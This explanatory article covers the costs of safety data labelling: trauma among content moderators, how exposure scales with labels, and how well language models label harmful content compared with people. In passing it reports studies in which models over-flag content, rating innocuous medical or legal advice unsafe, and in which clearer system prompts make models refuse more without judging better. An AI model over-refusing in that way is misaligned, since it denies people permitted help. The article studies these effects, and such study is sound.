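In court documents seen by AFP, people suing Scale AI made similar complaints about safety work, saying they had to talk with a chatbot about how to commit suicide or poison someone. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but told AFP that it warns workers in advance about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. These protections are less useful to workers who lose income when they stop.

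The best clinical evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts and videos can stay on a platform. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for a technology company's contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also studied 45 people in the United States. Some were moderators, and the rest were data labellers and technical support staff who didn't expect to see much graphic content.

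About 26% of the moderators in each sample scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% scored above the one for depression. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% of people exposed to potentially traumatic events develop post-traumatic stress disorder. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis. In the American sample, trained interviewers also assessed participants, and moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is very imprecise because it is based on only 45 people, but moderators' post-traumatic symptoms were also much more severe, by 1.5 standard deviations.

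The comparison group included data labellers, so the comparison suggests that the graphic material, or something else about moderation, adds to the strain of ordinary data work. It doesn't prove this, because people weren't randomly assigned to the jobs and those who became moderators may have differed from the others before they started.

Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier surveys which found that distress rose with exposure. Based on their own results, they also emphasise working conditions and how people cope. Moderators who thought their workplace cared less about wellness had more severe depression. People with frequent negative thoughts about themselves also had worse symptoms, but such thoughts are typical of depression, so this finding provides little evidence about its cause.

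Turnover makes the harm to moderators harder to measure. The international survey included only people who were still moderating after at least three months. It excluded anyone who had quit in distress, which would make the actual harm greater than the results suggest. People in poor health may also be unable to afford to leave.

Each time an annotator leaves, the dataset maker also has to train a replacement. In the example budget, this costs $90 in training wages, plus another screening test. That is small compared with the harm to the person who left, so a company that considers only its own costs has little financial reason to prevent that harm.

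### More labels mean more exposure

If half of 10,000 items are harmful, three labels per item require 15,000 viewings of harmful material, and twenty labels per item require 100,000. A larger pool of annotators can still reduce how much each person sees. Thirty annotators splitting the 15,000 viewings evenly would see 500 harmful items each, while 2,000 annotators splitting the 100,000 would see 50 each.

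Which design does less harm depends on how risk grows with exposure. If every viewing adds the same small risk, the second design does more harm in total because it has nearly seven times as many viewings. If a few dozen items are harmless to most people and the danger comes from months of repetition, the second design is safer. The moderator studies can't show which is true, because moderators see far more than 50 items.

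Rastogi and colleagues took several inexpensive precautions. They recruited only people who had opted in to such studies and showed them examples before the task began. Each image stayed hidden until the annotator chose to see it, and annotators could skip an image or leave the study. Skipping protects annotators, but it may also remove the strongest objections from the data, so a team should record which images people skip and count skips separately from "safe" ratings.

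Gauthier and colleagues also recommend limits on daily exposure, supportive teams and training in how to cope, which cost more. A ten-minute paid break in every hour raises the cost of labelling by 20%, from $7,500 to $9,000 in the example budget. If the breaks are unpaid, the cost of labelling doesn't change, but the annotators' effective wage falls from $15 to $12.50 an hour.

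## Language models as annotators

Labelling costs less and exposes fewer people to harmful material when a language model labels most of the items. Usually, people label a small set of items and settle the definitions, a model labels the rest using that set as examples, and people check a sample of the model's labels.

### 56,931 labels for $22

Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, give an unusually full account of the cost. To study what each sentence contributes when a model reasons its way to a harmful answer, they took 1,018 chains of reasoning from four models and gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels, such as "refusal suppression" or "risk acknowledgement". Eight people who had passed a screening test labelled 691 of the sentences (about 1.2%), with four people judging each sentence. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in one group of four and 0.80 in the other. After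 the annotators and researchers discussed the disagreements, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset for $22.38.

The $22.38 bill works out to about 0.04 cents per label. Paying a person $15 an hour to label each sentence once, at 15 seconds per sentence, would cost about $3,560. The $22.38 doesn't include the human work, and it may not reflect the usual price of such a job. Input averaged about 593 tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) per sentence. That is surprisingly few, because each request was meant to contain the definitions, the examples and the whole chain of reasoning, which averaged 56 sentences. The researchers may have left reused text out of the count, but even a bill ten times as large would be small compared with the $3,560 in wages.

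The check on the model's labels was weaker. Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label appeared in the human set and in the full dataset, and found the two distributions very similar. This doesn't show that individual labels are right. If a model wrongly called 20 harmful sentences harmless and 20 harmless ones harmful, the totals would stay the same but 40 labels would be wrong. A better check would keep a few hundred human labels hidden from the model and count how many the model matched.

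Some projects use no human labels. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five models sort 3,133 prompts into requests for working malicious code and requests for security knowledge. They report a kappa of 0.876 and unanimous labels on 69.3% of prompts. If all five models had labelled every prompt, that rate of unanimity would limit kappa to about 0.75, so some labels were probably missing. High agreement among models also doesn't show that people would agree with them. As evidence that people would, Young and Moody cite an earlier comparison between GPT-4 and the DICES annotators.

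### Matching the average annotator

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the 350 DICES conversations, then correlated its ratings with the share of 112 annotators who had called each conversation unsafe. The correlation was 0.59 when they reduced GPT-4's ratings to safe or unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator. GPT-4's correlation was higher than that of about 81% of the annotators.

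A model that roughly tracks the general view can easily correlate with the average label better than the median annotator does, because each person's labels reflect individual quirks that largely cancel out in the average. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the average (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

A model that matches the average human rating may tell us little about the spread of views, because an average, like a soft label, doesn't show who objected. The model's predictions can also correlate highly with the share of people who object and still be far from the actual percentages. If 10%, 30% and 50% of people object to three replies and a model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is perfect.

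Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two ethnic groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers barely correlated with the actual differences. GPT-4 also differed from the majority in consistent ways. It rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators had called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a sensitive subject such as medicine or law. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators had called safe, and in 15 of those the chatbot had made a biased statement or responded neutrally to one, much as in the exchange about "scrawny" people. GPT-4's labels would therefore have been more lenient about advice and stricter about bias than the crowd's.

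### How newer models compare with people

Newer models can rank comments in nearly the same order as people do. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on social media comments that people had rated with ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The researchers used a *Rasch model*, which separates how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater gives hateful ratings:

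log(*p*ₖ/*p*ₖ₋₁) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − answer's threshold

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the rater chooses answer *k*, and *p*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. Scores based only on the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scores.

However, all nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median person. This leaning varied by question and by the group a comment was about, so a dataset maker could not correct it just by moving the threshold. Relative to their general leaning, the models were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" and mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All nine were especially likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. The rank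 correlation does not show these differences.

The way the task is presented also affects models' ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the less capable models became significantly less likely to rate text as hateful. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving a higher hatefulness rating fell by almost half.

Agreement between language models and people on individual safety labels varies between datasets. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between a model and people and 0.76 between people. That comparison used only 90 items, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The average kappa was 0.64 between GPT-4o's labels and the human audit in *IndicSafe*, and 0.59 between the models' labels and the initial human labels in *AICompanionBench*.

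*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as counsellors, reports that a model agreed with mental health experts on 78–87% of replies, but with a kappa of only 0.33–0.39. The model flagged more than 91% of the replies that the experts considered harmful, so the low kappa suggests that it also flagged many of the harmless ones.

Kappa depends on how common harm is, so these figures can't show which model is best. They also depend on how difficult the items are. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which isn't about safety, had five people judge each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies. A model that gave yes-or-no verdicts matched them on 93% of those replies and did worse where people were more divided.

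Models can also influence which items people check. For AICompanionBench, models narrowed 43,851 conversations to the 8,666 that at least two of them had flagged. The human annotator worked on conversations from that smaller set, so the kappa of 0.59 can't reflect harms that the models missed during the initial filtering.

### Predicting how people will split

A model could still help by predicting which items people will disagree on, even if the disagreement doesn't show in its own labels. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models of very different sizes on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. Asking a model what share of people would choose a label almost always worked better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers.

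Some models learn to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the most divisive items, these models beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. In the 40 examples the researchers read, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

Human labels remained valuable. On a random sample of Gab posts, a small model trained on people's votes predicted their variance with a correlation of 0.55, versus 0.46 for the best general-purpose model. On the most divisive Gab posts, the best general-purpose model was more accurate than the small one, but it still missed the actual share by 17 percentage points on average. Always answering "50%" would have done at least as well, because the researchers had chosen posts where the minority's share was between a third and a half. The models had no information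 about this selection, but the comparison shows how little of the variation among these posts they captured. Newer models may do better.

### Three models and a 300-line definition

The case for models is stronger when the task is to apply a written policy. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a system that Berlin and Swanda developed at Cisco. They wrote a long definition for each harm category, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long.

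Three people and three models from different companies used the same definitions to judge 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, each group was not unanimous on whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
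| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, these rates correspond to about 118 and 33 actual conversations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

Some of the gap probably reflects better labels. Berlin and Swanda read the 91 cases where the human majority and the model majority disagreed, and found two common human mistakes. Human annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and left non-violent crime unmarked even though both applied. They also flagged content that sounded harmful but fell outside the definition, such as a death threat with no identifiable target.

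The models also seem to have used the definitions instead of relying only on tendencies they already shared. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition and in 1.0 with the full definition. Any tendencies from training were the same in both conditions, so they alone would not explain the drop.

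That improvement is less certain than it looks. The full definition excludes many conversations that the short one would cover, and models that flag few conversations agree more often by chance. Berlin and Swanda had as few as 16 positive cases of harassment under the full definition, so the overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the models agree on the harmful conversations.

The comparison between models and people was also uneven. Each model answered a separate question for each category, while the annotators seem to have treated the categories as alternatives. The researchers had also refined the category definitions by finding conversations on which models disagreed and rewording the definitions to resolve the disagreements. They used other data for this, but the process still favours wording that models interpret consistently.

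Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models instructions of varying clarity. Clearer instructions made the models more likely to refuse, but didn't reliably make them better at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. Labelling is a different task, but a detailed definition could similarly make several models stricter or more lenient together, which would raise agreement more than accuracy.

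Berlin and Swanda's results are good evidence that models apply a long policy more consistently than people do, but weaker evidence that they apply it more correctly. A fairer test would have people answer one category at a time, then compare both the people's and the models' labels with those of experts who had not seen anyone else's.

### What a panel of 32 models adds

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested whether a dataset maker could recover the spread of human views by asking many different models. They used 32 models from ten companies and tried to estimate the share of people who chose each label on each item. The main data were 3,000 short reasoning problems from three tasks, with 100 human labels per problem. Each model gave a one-word answer to each problem.

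The researchers measured the squared distance between the models' vote shares and people's, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close:

effective size = *J*/*E*

*E* is the panel's average squared error, and *J* is the expected squared error of a single person's label. A random sample of *m* people has an expected error of *J*/*m*, so a panel with half the error of one person is equivalent to two people.

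Suppose 70% of people call a reply safe, and all 32 models do too. The panel's error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. One random person's expected error is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42. On this item, the 32 models are equivalent to about 2.3 people (0.42/0.18).

Li and colleagues calculated two other sizes. One measures how varied the models' errors are, again converted into a number of people. The other estimates how many independent votes the panel provides when each item has a single right answer. They repeated the calculations with a different set of 32 models on 1,000 online comments that many people had judged for toxicity.

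| Task | Matching people's vote shares | Variety of errors | Independent votes on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 3.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Is the comment toxic? | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The toxicity result is the most relevant to safety data. The panel of 32 models came about as close to the human vote shares as one or two random people would. A low score like this mainly shows that the panel is a poor substitute for a sample of opinion. The models could still be better than one or two people at finding the majority view. The researchers sampled comments across the whole range from rarely to almost always called toxic, so many were contested. If the shares were spread evenly over that range, a panel that unanimously gave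 the correct majority verdict on every comment would have an effective size of only 2.

Large panels add little because the models make similar errors. If each model's errors have the same variance and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, averaging *k* models leaves this fraction of the variance:

1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ

The toxicity results imply that ρ is roughly 0.56. Five models would leave about 65% of the variance, 32 leave 57%, and no number of similar models could bring it below 56%. For the three reasoning tasks, Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise the effective sizes only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

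Choosing models that make different errors helps more than adding models. On the toxicity comments, the five most accurate models had an effective size of about 1.2. Replacing up to two of them with less accurate models that made different mistakes raised this to about 1.5, as high as for all 32 models, and made the majority verdict slightly more accurate. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same comments, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Each model gave only a single verdict. Asking each one to predict the share of votes, as Ni and colleagues did, might work better.

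### Asking one model to answer as different people

Researchers can also tell a model whose views to represent. Rastogi and colleagues tried this on DIVE with a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. They gave it the image, the prompt and the annotators' instructions, then asked it to rate harm from the viewpoint of someone of a particular gender, age and ethnicity.

The model's average correlation with the group's ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.02 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. Adding examples didn't improve the correlation further. Kendall's tau compares the order of pairs of images. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means the model put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the group, compared with 51% at 0.02.

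That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that the model learned how the groups differ. The correlation rose by a similar amount for every group, and the baseline was so low that the model was hardly doing the task. Mentioning any kind of person might have improved its ratings. Giving the model the wrong profile for each group would test this, because the improvement should shrink if the model was using real differences between groups. A larger model would probably have a higher correlation, but would need the same test.

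### Cheaper labels and the work left for people

Models are most useful when a policy changes often. In the earlier example budget, relabelling 10,000 items with three human labels each would cost $9,750. At HarmThoughts' price per label, the same work would cost about $12. Conversations would cost more to label than sentences because they are longer, but even at a hundred times that price the team would save most of the money. It could also try several versions of a policy before choosing one, which few teams could afford with human labels.

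Using models also spares people much of the exposure to harmful material. For HarmThoughts, eight annotators read a few hundred sentences each instead of dividing nearly 57,000 among themselves. The benefit is greatest for graphic material where the policy is clear and the verdict is rarely in doubt.

The disadvantage is that a guard model trained on the labels learns the labelling model's mistakes, and a chatbot trained on the guard model's verdicts may learn them too. If the labelling model also wrote the test labels, copying its mistakes raises the guard model's score. Kakkar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on their labels, and its F1 on the test set was 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the best model without that training. Claude wrote most of the labels in the training and test sets, so part of the gain may come from learning Claude's labelling habits.

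A small random audit can easily miss such mistakes if they affect only a rare kind of item, so people should check extra items from rare subcategories and some that every model passed.

Shared blind spots are a particular concern with bias. Two image classifiers and the majority of DIVE's trained raters all passed 307 of the 450 images chosen for bias, while the diverse annotators found harm in many images that these checks had missed. People from the affected groups still need to judge this kind of material. Human labels are also needed to learn how opinion divides, because neither large panels of models nor demographic prompts have reproduced those divisions reliably.

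People also have to decide what the policy should be. After Berlin and Swanda wrote their detailed definitions, three leading models still produced 191 disagreements on real conversations. Many of the disagreements the researchers examined involved two rules that conflicted, such as a ban on slurs and an exception for education. Someone has to decide which rule matters more, and a majority vote among models would hide that choice.

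A team that needs only an overall rate, such as the share of replies that people would call unsafe, can combine human and model labels. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Li and colleagues mention, takes the model's average over all items and corrects it by the average gap between human and model labels on a random sample. If the model's labels correlate with people's average ratings at 0.59, as GPT-4's did on DICES, the best version of this correction gives about the same precision as 1.5 times as many human-labelled items (1/(1 − 0.59²)). At a correlation of 0.9, it gives the precision of more than five times as many. The correction applies only to the average, so the labels on individual items still contain the model's errors.
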